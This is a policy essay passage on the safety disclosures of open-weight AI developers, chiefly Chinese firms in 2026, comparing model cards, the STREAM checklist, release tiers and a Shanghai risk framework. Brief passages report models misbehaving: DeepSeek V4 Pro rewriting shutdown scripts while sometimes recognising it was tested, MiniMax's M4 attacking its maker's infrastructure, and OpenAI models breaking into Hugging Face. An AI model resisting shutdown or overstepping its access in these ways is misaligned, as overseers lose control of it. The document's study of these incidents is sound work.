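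OpenAI did extra work because it was releasing weights, Google did more for its closed model, Gemini, than for its open model, Gemma, and Alibaba reported little for open or closed models until late 2026. Openness has no consistent effect across these companies. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini was stronger than Gemma, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max ten months after the survey of its open models' cards. Alibaba also did not say whether it kept Qwen4-Max closed for safety or commercial reasons.

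Money explains little about whether a company publishes anything. Moonshot included a safety section and Alibaba did not, although Moonshot was then worth about a hundredth as much as Alibaba's parent group. A company's value is only a rough guide to the size of its safety team, but writing a few pages about completed tests costs little. Money matters more for running the tests. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, and few small companies could spend that much on a model version they never intend to release.

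### What companies gain from open weights

Developers' reasons for releasing weights help explain whom their documentation is for. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese laboratories were by 2025 fairly consistent in saying that open release earns them credibility in the global AI community and that the people who adapt a model help improve it. The companies also hope that free models will lead people to paid services.

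Developers have different business plans. Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business and can profit when people run Qwen on it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba more customers in the region. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no large cloud business and worked with partners to install models for clients. By one count, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025.

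Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that open releases help start-ups attract investment and talent. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for start-ups to serve users while training their next model, which led Moonshot to stop taking subscriptions. Webster, who also co-wrote the Stanford brief, bases his analysis partly on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

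Developers with any of these aims benefit from showing that a model is useful. An engineer choosing between Qwen and Kimi wants coding scores, and an investor wants proof that the company can compete. A government client that needs security documents can ask for them privately, but most people who download the model can't, and they pay the developer nothing. The 2025 technical reports for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 fit this pattern, with detailed benchmark results but, according to the brief, no safety section.

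American companies had competitive reasons to release open weights too. President Trump called DeepSeek-R1 a "wake-up call", and in July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan described open-weight models as a strategic asset. The following month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Meinhardt and colleagues think Chinese releases probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights. But OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for extra testing, so competition to publish weights does not always lead to thin safety documentation.

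Developers' statements don't differ consistently by country. In its December policy, DeepSeek defended open weights as good for research, economic innovation, transparency and society's defences. ChinaTechNews reports that Moonshot also presented open weights as helping defenders. Mistral left users to moderate its older models, while Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Companies write such statements partly to promote their products, so their test results are better evidence of their priorities.

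### Customs and the appeal to national character

Some of the variation comes from habit. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from the same developer tend to resemble each other. A team that reuses last year's template will probably repeat last year's omissions. Habits are easier to change than laws or business models. Tencent, for example, published an 81-page system card for Hy4 without needing a new law.

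Foreign readers can misjudge what a Chinese company has disclosed because, as Webster points out, Mandarin generally uses the same word for "safety" and "security". A Chinese "security assessment" may cover political content, while a document on "safety" may concern protection against hackers. Someone who only searches for the word could conclude that a company had tested for biological weapons risks when it had tested for subversive content, or could miss a relevant test under an unfamiliar heading.

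Some Chinese researchers share Western researchers' concerns about AI's dangers, which is evidence against cultural indifference. The newsletter Import AI describes a study of about 100 pages in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested around 20 Chinese and Western models. The study focused on risks similar to those Western laboratories examine and reached similar results. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an opinion column, reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie thinks self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep every country safe.

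Despite Tang's concern, Z.ai published no safeguard results with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The following month, the Future of Life Institute still judged Z.ai more transparent than other Chinese companies. Moonshot published a safety section while Z.ai did not, Meta published less than OpenAI, and several Chinese companies changed their practice within a few months. A supposed national attitude to secrecy can't explain these differences.

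### China as a single threat or a varied industry

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler argues for treating Chinese models as a national security threat because of the political system behind them. The argument is his own, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. He previously worked on AI policy at the US State Department, and he consulted dozens of experts in government, industry and civil society.

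Remler's argument starts with the Communist Party's power over companies. A 2017 law requires all Chinese organisations to support national intelligence work, and he concludes that the state can use any company as an instrument. It can also use AI directly, for example in military operations, hacking, censorship or surveillance. Chinese models can spread through open weights and low prices, bringing political bias and security flaws into other countries' systems and making those countries dependent on Chinese technology. Remler considers this spread harmful even if nobody in Beijing orders it.

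Remler also wants governments to judge Chinese models' capabilities in absolute terms, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better at it. This argument is sound and applies to American open-weight models too. It also shows the weakness in DeepSeek's relative release levels.

He recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI, which is part of the department, took 31 days to do this for GLM-5.2, too long for companies that install a model in its first week. But 72 hours is very little time for careful testing, and the EU's code suggests at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations. A preliminary result within three days, followed by a full one, would be more realistic.

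Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, including start-ups, large technology companies and university laboratories, and reach no single verdict on them. DeepSeek apparently succeeded with little direct state support, and the government helped the sector mostly through education, research funding and computing infrastructure. The brief finds no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced Chinese AI systems. It recommends studying how people use the models and working with Chinese laboratories on subjects such as incident reporting, which can be discussed without revealing sensitive technology.

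The Stanford brief cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were far easier to misuse than American ones, and some evidence that Chinese developers pay less attention to safety. It warns that a safety lapse in China could affect people anywhere, because Chinese models spread so widely.

The two assessments mostly address different questions. Remler considers what the Chinese state could do with these models and what their spread could do to the United States, while the Stanford brief covers who makes the models and why. The state's legal power over companies is a reason for caution with all Chinese models, especially in sensitive government systems. But that power explains disclosure poorly, because Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all subject to it and their documents differed. The Stanford approach is more useful for judging a particular model, though the brief dates from December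 2025 and uses four hand-picked model families as examples.

Remler argues that Western researchers and regulators concentrated on American developers and gave Chinese ones "a free pass". Outside scrutiny gives companies a reason to publish their own results, since otherwise the only results available will be someone else's. In the months after *Red Lines* appeared, government agencies, non-profits and Cohere published critical tests of Chinese models, and several Chinese developers began to disclose more.

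### Why Chinese developers disclosed more in late 2026

In her column of 1 December, Thorbecke groups together recent safety measures by Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. She describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to publish a system card with independent evaluations of frontier risks. The table lists these measures beside events that might have prompted them.

| Month (2026) | Outside events | Chinese developers |
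|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face; Britain and the US assess Kimi K3 | |
| August | The EU gains the power to fine developers | Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 for security testing |
| September | China updates its AI safety framework; Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue on advanced AI | |
| October | Reuters reports the 3.6% figure; China proposes export controls; Cohere reports on Qwen | Moonshot describes its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
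| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Tencent launches Hy4, Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, and Concordia AI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek |
| December | | DeepSeek posts its release policy, then removes it |

The Shenzhen meeting came too late to explain Z.ai's delay or Moonshot's cuts. Other causes are harder to rule out, because a company may need months to change a model but only days to decide to write about the change.

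#### Rising capability and hacking incidents

The explanation with the most direct evidence is models' rising hacking ability. It led Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3 and Moonshot to cut security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure. Developers have a strong reason to act when their own computers are in danger, whatever their government thinks.

Model capability explains why developers added new safeguards better than it explains why they published new documents. Moonshot could have removed the security data without saying so. Instead, it published test scores showing that the released model could still write exploits well. It may have wanted credit for restraint, or expected outsiders to measure the model's ability anyway.

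Incidents elsewhere probably added to the pressure. Stan connects Alibaba's safety measures for Qwen4-Max with the scrutiny that followed Cohere's report on an earlier Qwen model. Cohere published that report on 26 October, and Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max 16 days later, on 11 November. Alibaba almost certainly could not have filtered the data and retrained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in that time, but it could have given safety more space in the launch announcement.

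#### Politics at home

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness", but he also called for security and controllability, and ended his speech with a warning about loss of control. Some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster cites Xi's remarks on security and control to argue that Beijing wants both openness and security, and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risks acceptable.

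Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change this. Running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the state closely monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to prompt a crackdown. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought tighter regulation might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier.

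The government's draft export controls fit that prediction. They would restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities and ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malicious software, according to ChinaTechNews. The draft appeared about a week before Moonshot announced its cuts. Moonshot must have started training the filtered model before the draft appeared, so the published draft can't have caused the filtering, though the company might have known that controls were coming. The draft may also have influenced how Moonshot described its work.

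China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September, addresses loss of control more explicitly, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Companies that expect regulation have reason to act early, either to prepare for the rules or to persuade officials that strict ones are unnecessary. Thorbecke adds that the party's concern with control gives it little reason to tolerate AI that escapes human direction. Domestic politics is therefore a plausible cause, but none of these measures required companies to publish test results.

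#### Diplomacy and the EU

At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American policy group, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Trump also opposed a slowdown. The summits may have made AI safety a more acceptable subject for Chinese companies, especially as Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but they did not require companies to disclose anything.

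Chinese companies may also have followed American ones. Liu (刘) discusses DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's announcement on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. But Anthropic announced that delay only three days before DeepSeek posted its policy, and a 12-page policy with a new committee almost certainly took longer than that to prepare. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

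The best sign of European influence is the wording of DeepSeek's policy, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and covers the same four dangers as the EU's code of practice. DeepSeek offers its models in Europe, where the Commission can now enforce the AI Act. But DeepSeek took its red lines from a Chinese framework, and a company can adopt the EU's terms without fearing its fines. Thorbecke, who discusses pressure on Chinese developers from home and abroad, does not mention EU enforcement.

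#### What the timing cannot settle

Nearly all the suspected causes intensified between July and November, so their order can rule out a few causal links but can't show how much the others mattered. The five companies also aren't independent cases, because they compete for the same customers and watch one another's releases. After Moonshot published its cuts, silence from Tencent or Alibaba would have been more noticeable. The five disclosures might therefore reflect one shared cause, or one company's decision and four responses to it.

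Future releases of weaker models will provide better evidence of why companies disclose. Their documents should still be thin if companies disclose mainly because their models have become dangerous, but fuller if customers, competitors or regulators now expect disclosure. DeepSeek promised a model card and a summary of test results with every general-purpose model, so its next small release will be a useful test.

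## What a common disclosure standard could contain

The Chinese companies that disclosed more in late 2026 each chose their own tests and headings, as American and European developers do, so readers still can't compare two releases line by line. Four proposals cover different parts of the problem: a safety card for open-weight models, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, a set of release tiers, and a risk-management framework from China.

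### A card for models that people will alter

Chae and colleagues, who found little detail in existing model cards, designed a safety card for models that people download, change and republish. Benchmark scores are optional on the card. Chae and colleagues most want developers to describe the model's origins and its behaviour under misuse, because they think nobody can interpret a model's safety behaviour without knowing which other models shaped it.

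| Part of the card | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Identity | Version, type, size, tools the model can use, training computation in one of three bands, intended and discouraged uses |
| Origins | The base model; any model that wrote training data, graded answers or served as a pattern to imitate; whether this affected abilities, style or refusals |
| Safety training | Each stage of training, whether people or another model gave the feedback, and whether red-teamers came from outside |
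| Tested behaviour | Responses to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks; the number of questions and who graded the answers |
| Effects of openness | Whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards, how much effort that takes and which method works best |
| Gaps | Known failures and anything the developer did not test |
| Altered versions | What people who change the model should retest and update |

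The bands for training computation divide at 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and 10^26, the Californian threshold. A developer would tick one to show which legal duties apply, and readers often can't work this out from the weights.

The card is weakest on the most serious dangers. Its sample subjects are medical advice, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety. It has a tick-box for malicious code but no field for biological weapons or hacking ability. A developer could complete every recommended part for a model that is as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro at attacking networks and never mention that ability. The card also has no field for reporting refusals of harmless requests.

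### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. The team included people from METR and SecureBio, which both reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests that summer. It also took comments from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
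|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | The attacker and harm in mind, the scores that would show the ability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were, who or what graded them, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers drew out the model's best work |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
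| Baseline | 5 | Which people took the test and how they did, or why a human comparison made no sense |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would overturn it, expected progress, time allowed to study the results before release, and disagreements |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so they never all apply to the same test. For example, 23 apply to a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline.

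An invented example from McCaslin and colleagues shows why developers should explain their thresholds. A developer tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting questions, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, since the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill, so the developer would have to test further. Without this explanation, readers would see scores of 58% and 62% as nearly identical.

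Graders count only what appears in the model report itself. OpenAI's two gpt-oss documents describe the same human score differently. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to state in one place whose score it was.

STREAM grades the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a poor test. The first version leaves out red-teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues think they could extend the standard to hacking fairly easily.

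### Tiers of release

Özcan and colleagues are more concerned with what developers do after testing. In *Beyond the Binary* they argue that a developer should open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. They don't number their tiers, but they describe four outcomes:

- Anyone can download a model that a credible assessment finds to be low-risk.
- Only vetted researchers can download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value.
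- Researchers can experiment with a model in a closed environment, without receiving the weights.
- The developer releases nothing if no form of access is safe enough.

Vetted downloads follow the example of medical research, where collections such as the UK Biobank check applicants before sharing data. Vetting helps with choosing recipients but is less effective at preventing leaks. If a single researcher posts the weights or is hacked, the release becomes permanently public. The closed environment is therefore safer, although it rules out some research that needs the weights.

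Özcan and colleagues would have government AI institutes set the thresholds, working with specialists. They point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the chemical weapons treaty. They would like formal international standards eventually, but consider bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization too slow for AI.

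### The framework from Shanghai and Beijing

Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* in July 2026. It is unrelated to the Chinese government's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues, who adapted the Concordia AI framework for open weights in November, describe a six-stage process: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, evaluate the result, reduce the risk and oversee the whole process. For hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" give early warning of them. The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.

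The original framework relies on identity checks on users, API filters and supervision of where the model runs for yellow-zone models. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. In their adaptation, Tse and colleagues replace them with staged or restricted release, and say worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary. They also want developers to consider other kinds of tampering, such as editing individual weights or merging two models. After any material change to the training, tools or method of release, the developer should retest the affected parts.

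The developer sets a threshold by weighing the setting in which people will use the model, the likely attackers, the model's abilities after tampering, and society's capacity to withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. No formula combines these factors, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues accept that a model could be tolerable in a well-prepared country but not in another. Published weights reach both countries, so the less prepared one would logically have to set the limit. Tse and colleagues don't address this problem.

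Their adaptation omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. In the same month, Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown far more often without guardrails, and people who download the model get it without them. This looks like such evidence, although the model often recognised that it was being tested.

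### Where the proposals overlap

| Item | Safety card | STREAM | Release tiers | Framework 2.0, as adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested | Yes | Yes | No | Retest after material changes |
| Safeguards on or off during tests | Not stated | Yes | No | Judge abilities without added safeguards |
| Results after tampering | Effort needed to bypass safeguards | Only if testers altered the model | Tests against specific threats | Yes |
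| Refusals of harmful requests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refusals of harmless requests | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison | Base model | People, or another reference point | No | Other models and existing tools |
| Role for outsiders | Red-teaming | Vouching for withheld details | Setting thresholds | Audits of the strongest models |
| What was left out | Untested areas | Withheld details | No | No |

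All four give outsiders some role, and three would have developers compare the model with something else. Only STREAM has a procedure for withheld details. None covers refusals of harmless requests, though China's national standard does. The EU Code's model report includes most of the other items, but developers submit it to the AI Office.

### A short common report

Developers could combine these items in a public report of two or three pages with seven entries. They would have to fill in every entry, even if only with "not tested" or "not published". Each company could keep its own thresholds and attach a longer report. The table shows the entries for gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on what is already public. The DeepSeek column draws on Concordia AI's public summary, and the 84-page report it summarizes may fill some of the gaps.

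| Entry | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, with dates | Released version; results came out with the weights in August 2025. Gap: some hacking results are from a slightly earlier version | Version of 13 August 2026; results came out on 26 November. Gap: no confirmation that the API ran the published weights |
| Results without service-layer guardrails | Below OpenAI's High level in biology, hacking and AI research | Dangerous abilities below the best open and closed models; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases |
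| Results after worst-case fine-tuning | Below High in biology and hacking. Gap: AI research | Gap: no fine-tuning |
| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | Harmful: reported before and after retraining. Gap: no rate found for harmless requests | Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points under attack. Gap: neither refusal rate |
| Comparison models | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking. Gap: the open models had less help than gpt-oss | DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol |
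| Outside tester and its terms | SecureBio ran tests; METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method. Gap: no payment terms found | Concordia AI; fee agreed in advance, no veto for DeepSeek. Gap: no mention of its joint work with Z.ai |
| What was withheld and why | The fine-tuned versions and some training details. Gap: no full list with reasons | Gap: no statement |

OpenAI did more than DeepSeek to find out what an attacker could achieve, but DeepSeek gave its outside tester more independence. Readers would want a company to do both.

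The refusal entry would be the easiest gap to fill, because DeepSeek probably has both refusal rates for its chatbot from China's refusal test. It would still need to run the questions on the weights alone and report dangerous requests separately from political ones. Worst-case fine-tuning of V4 Pro would take far more resources.

If a developer has filtered its training data, the first entry should also state at which stage it did so and how much data it removed. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit the amount removed.

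### Objections

#### Published details could help attackers

Publishing a biology question with a good answer could give readers instructions for causing harm, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact the dangerous parts. In their sample question about altering a pathogen, the pathogen's name and some 600 words of procedure are redacted, but readers can still see the type of task, the length of the answer and that the task was of about average difficulty. A developer can also leave out an item without losing marks if it gives the details to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about them. Several companies already share many details of their tests with national AI institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), so this would often mean adding a statement to an existing arrangement.

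Most entries in the common report are scores, names and dates, which are of little use to an attacker. The safety card's field for the most effective way to bypass the safeguards is riskier, because the developer can't fix the weakness in copies that people already have. For that field, the public report should give only the effort required, such as hours of computing time.

#### Small developers cannot afford the tests

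Writing the disclosure takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues tried out their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. Testing takes much more work, and Tse and colleagues would scale it to the model's capability. A release that surpasses the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them could have a simplified evaluation. A small company with a weak model could then write "not tested" under worst-case fine-tuning and cite its comparison scores as the reason. The exemption has to depend on the model's capability rather than the company's size, because a small company can publish a very capable model.

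Chae and colleagues want anyone who republishes an altered model to update its model card and at least spot-check its safety. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models, and few of the hobbyists behind them are likely to do this. A one-line notice that the original evaluation results no longer apply would be a more realistic minimum.

#### Forms invite box-ticking

Legal scholars have found that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform their intended readers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that people who read model cards are more expert. That is only partly convincing, because a busy engineer may check only that a card exists. Their own card has dozens of boxes, and a developer could tick the one for resisting role-play jailbreaks after a single test.

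McCaslin and colleagues guard against this better by asking for particulars. They removed criteria of doubtful value to readers and had five people score two real model reports to find wording that graders interpreted differently. In the common report, developers should likewise give the number of questions and attempts behind every result. This won't stop a company from choosing an easy test, but it will make the choice easier to spot.

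#### Nobody can check the claims

This objection is stronger against closed models. When weights are open, anyone with the hardware can rerun the guardrail-free and refusal tests on the named version, if the developer used public questions. Outsiders can't download the version that the developer trained to be dangerous, but a skilled team can train its own. If that team's version scores much higher, the developer didn't try hard enough.

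Selective reporting is harder to detect. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tuned several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They worry that the same could happen with safety tests. Developers could reduce this concern by registering their tests in advance with an outside body, along with the results that would change their conclusion. Chae and colleagues add that a false claim is harder to sustain when the model card, use policy and licence must agree, though this helps little with test scores, which appear only in the card.

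#### Rivals will not share a standard

Companies have a reason to withhold safety findings if their competitors stay silent, because a company that discloses a risk can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which flagged a possible weapons risk in its closed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while DeepSeek published an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks with few restrictions.

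Companies are also not close to agreeing on thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their safety frameworks share many methods but differ on risk tiers, how often to test, and how much margin to leave below a threshold. Some frameworks include deleting a model's weights as a possible response, while others go no further than pausing development. A common report avoids most of these disputes because companies can publish the same entries and draw different conclusions.

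Rivals appear able to work together on this. Z.ai staff helped to write the adapted framework, which drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. The American group FAR.AI co-hosted the Shanghai workshop. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the American-led review of open-weight safeguards, commented on a draft. This doesn't commit Z.ai to publishing any results, but it suggests that Chinese and Western specialists agree on much of what a good report would contain.

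### Who could make developers use it

#### Model-hosting sites

Hugging Face has the widest reach. It turned the model card from a research proposal into a standard file on each model's page. The file opens with a block of machine-readable information, but the sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional. According to Özcan and colleagues, a scanner called Guardian, which works with sites such as Hugging Face, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Guardian checks for problems such as hidden backdoors, which endanger the person who downloads the model, but it doesn't measure whether that person could use the model to attack others.

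Chae and colleagues propose that hosting sites make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Sites could start more simply by adding the seven entries to the machine-readable block and displaying "not reported" beside each empty one. They would not have to judge any model, and developers would have a reason to fill in the missing entries.

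A hosting site with strict disclosure rules could lose developers to a laxer one. ModelScope, the main Chinese hosting site, belongs to Alibaba, so Alibaba would be setting rules for its own Qwen models. Documentation also gets lost when people upload altered copies of models, and Tse and colleagues point out that use restrictions often disappear the same way. The revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues drafted would help a little, because it would require anyone who distributes an altered model to describe the change in an accompanying card.

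#### Large buyers

Governments and large companies could refuse to install a model without the report. So far, some have adopted models without published tests of their dangers, as Singapore's national AI programme did with Qwen3, though these adopters may have seen private documents. Ubicloud, however, commissioned and published its own safety comparison.

Buyers have the most influence over developers that sell hosting or installation. These buyers would probably insist on seeing refusal rates and on having an outside tester, since both affect their own users. They have much less reason to pay for worst-case fine-tuning tests, which measure how much harm a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it. A hospital that runs a model safely, for example, suffers almost none of the harm when a stranger retrains the same weights to attack someone else.

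#### Regulators

If regulators accepted one another's reports, a developer could write a single document for several countries. Regulators and lawmakers have taken only preliminary steps toward this. New York amended its law to match California's, and the EU's AI Office included Concordia AI in a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. Regulators would have to agree on those qualifications before they could trust a foreign test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the EU Code and California's SB 53, so a company could plausibly write one policy for both. Using one report on a particular model for both would be harder, because the EU receives model reports in confidence while California requires publication. The seven entries could be the public part of both reports.

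China's filings deal mainly with content, so they could not simply replace a Western report. The nearest thing to a starting point is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It has separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, run and use AI. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants model developers and open-source communities to strengthen their rules on disclosing risks. The framework is guidance, but the same committee wrote the technical document that became China's refusal test.

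#### Government AI institutes

Most government AI institutes can't order a company to publish anything. They are useful because they can test models and hold details that should stay secret. Britain's AISI has promoted "safety cases", in which a developer makes a specific claim about a system's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3 together within a week of its launch, which shows that two institutes can agree on tests and publish quickly.

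An international network of institutes adopted a mission statement in November 2024. Özcan and colleagues hoped the network would produce common standards, but by July 2025 its members had different priorities. Britain concentrated on the most advanced models, Singapore seemed more interested in particular applications, and the American institute's direction was uncertain.

China was not a founding member, which is a serious gap because its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek is unlikely to give the details of a biology test to an American or British agency, and foreign readers may not trust a Chinese agency's assurances. Each developer could instead give the details it withholds from the public to a body in its own country. The institutes would then need to agree only on what that body must check and report publicly, and would not have to exchange the withheld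 details.
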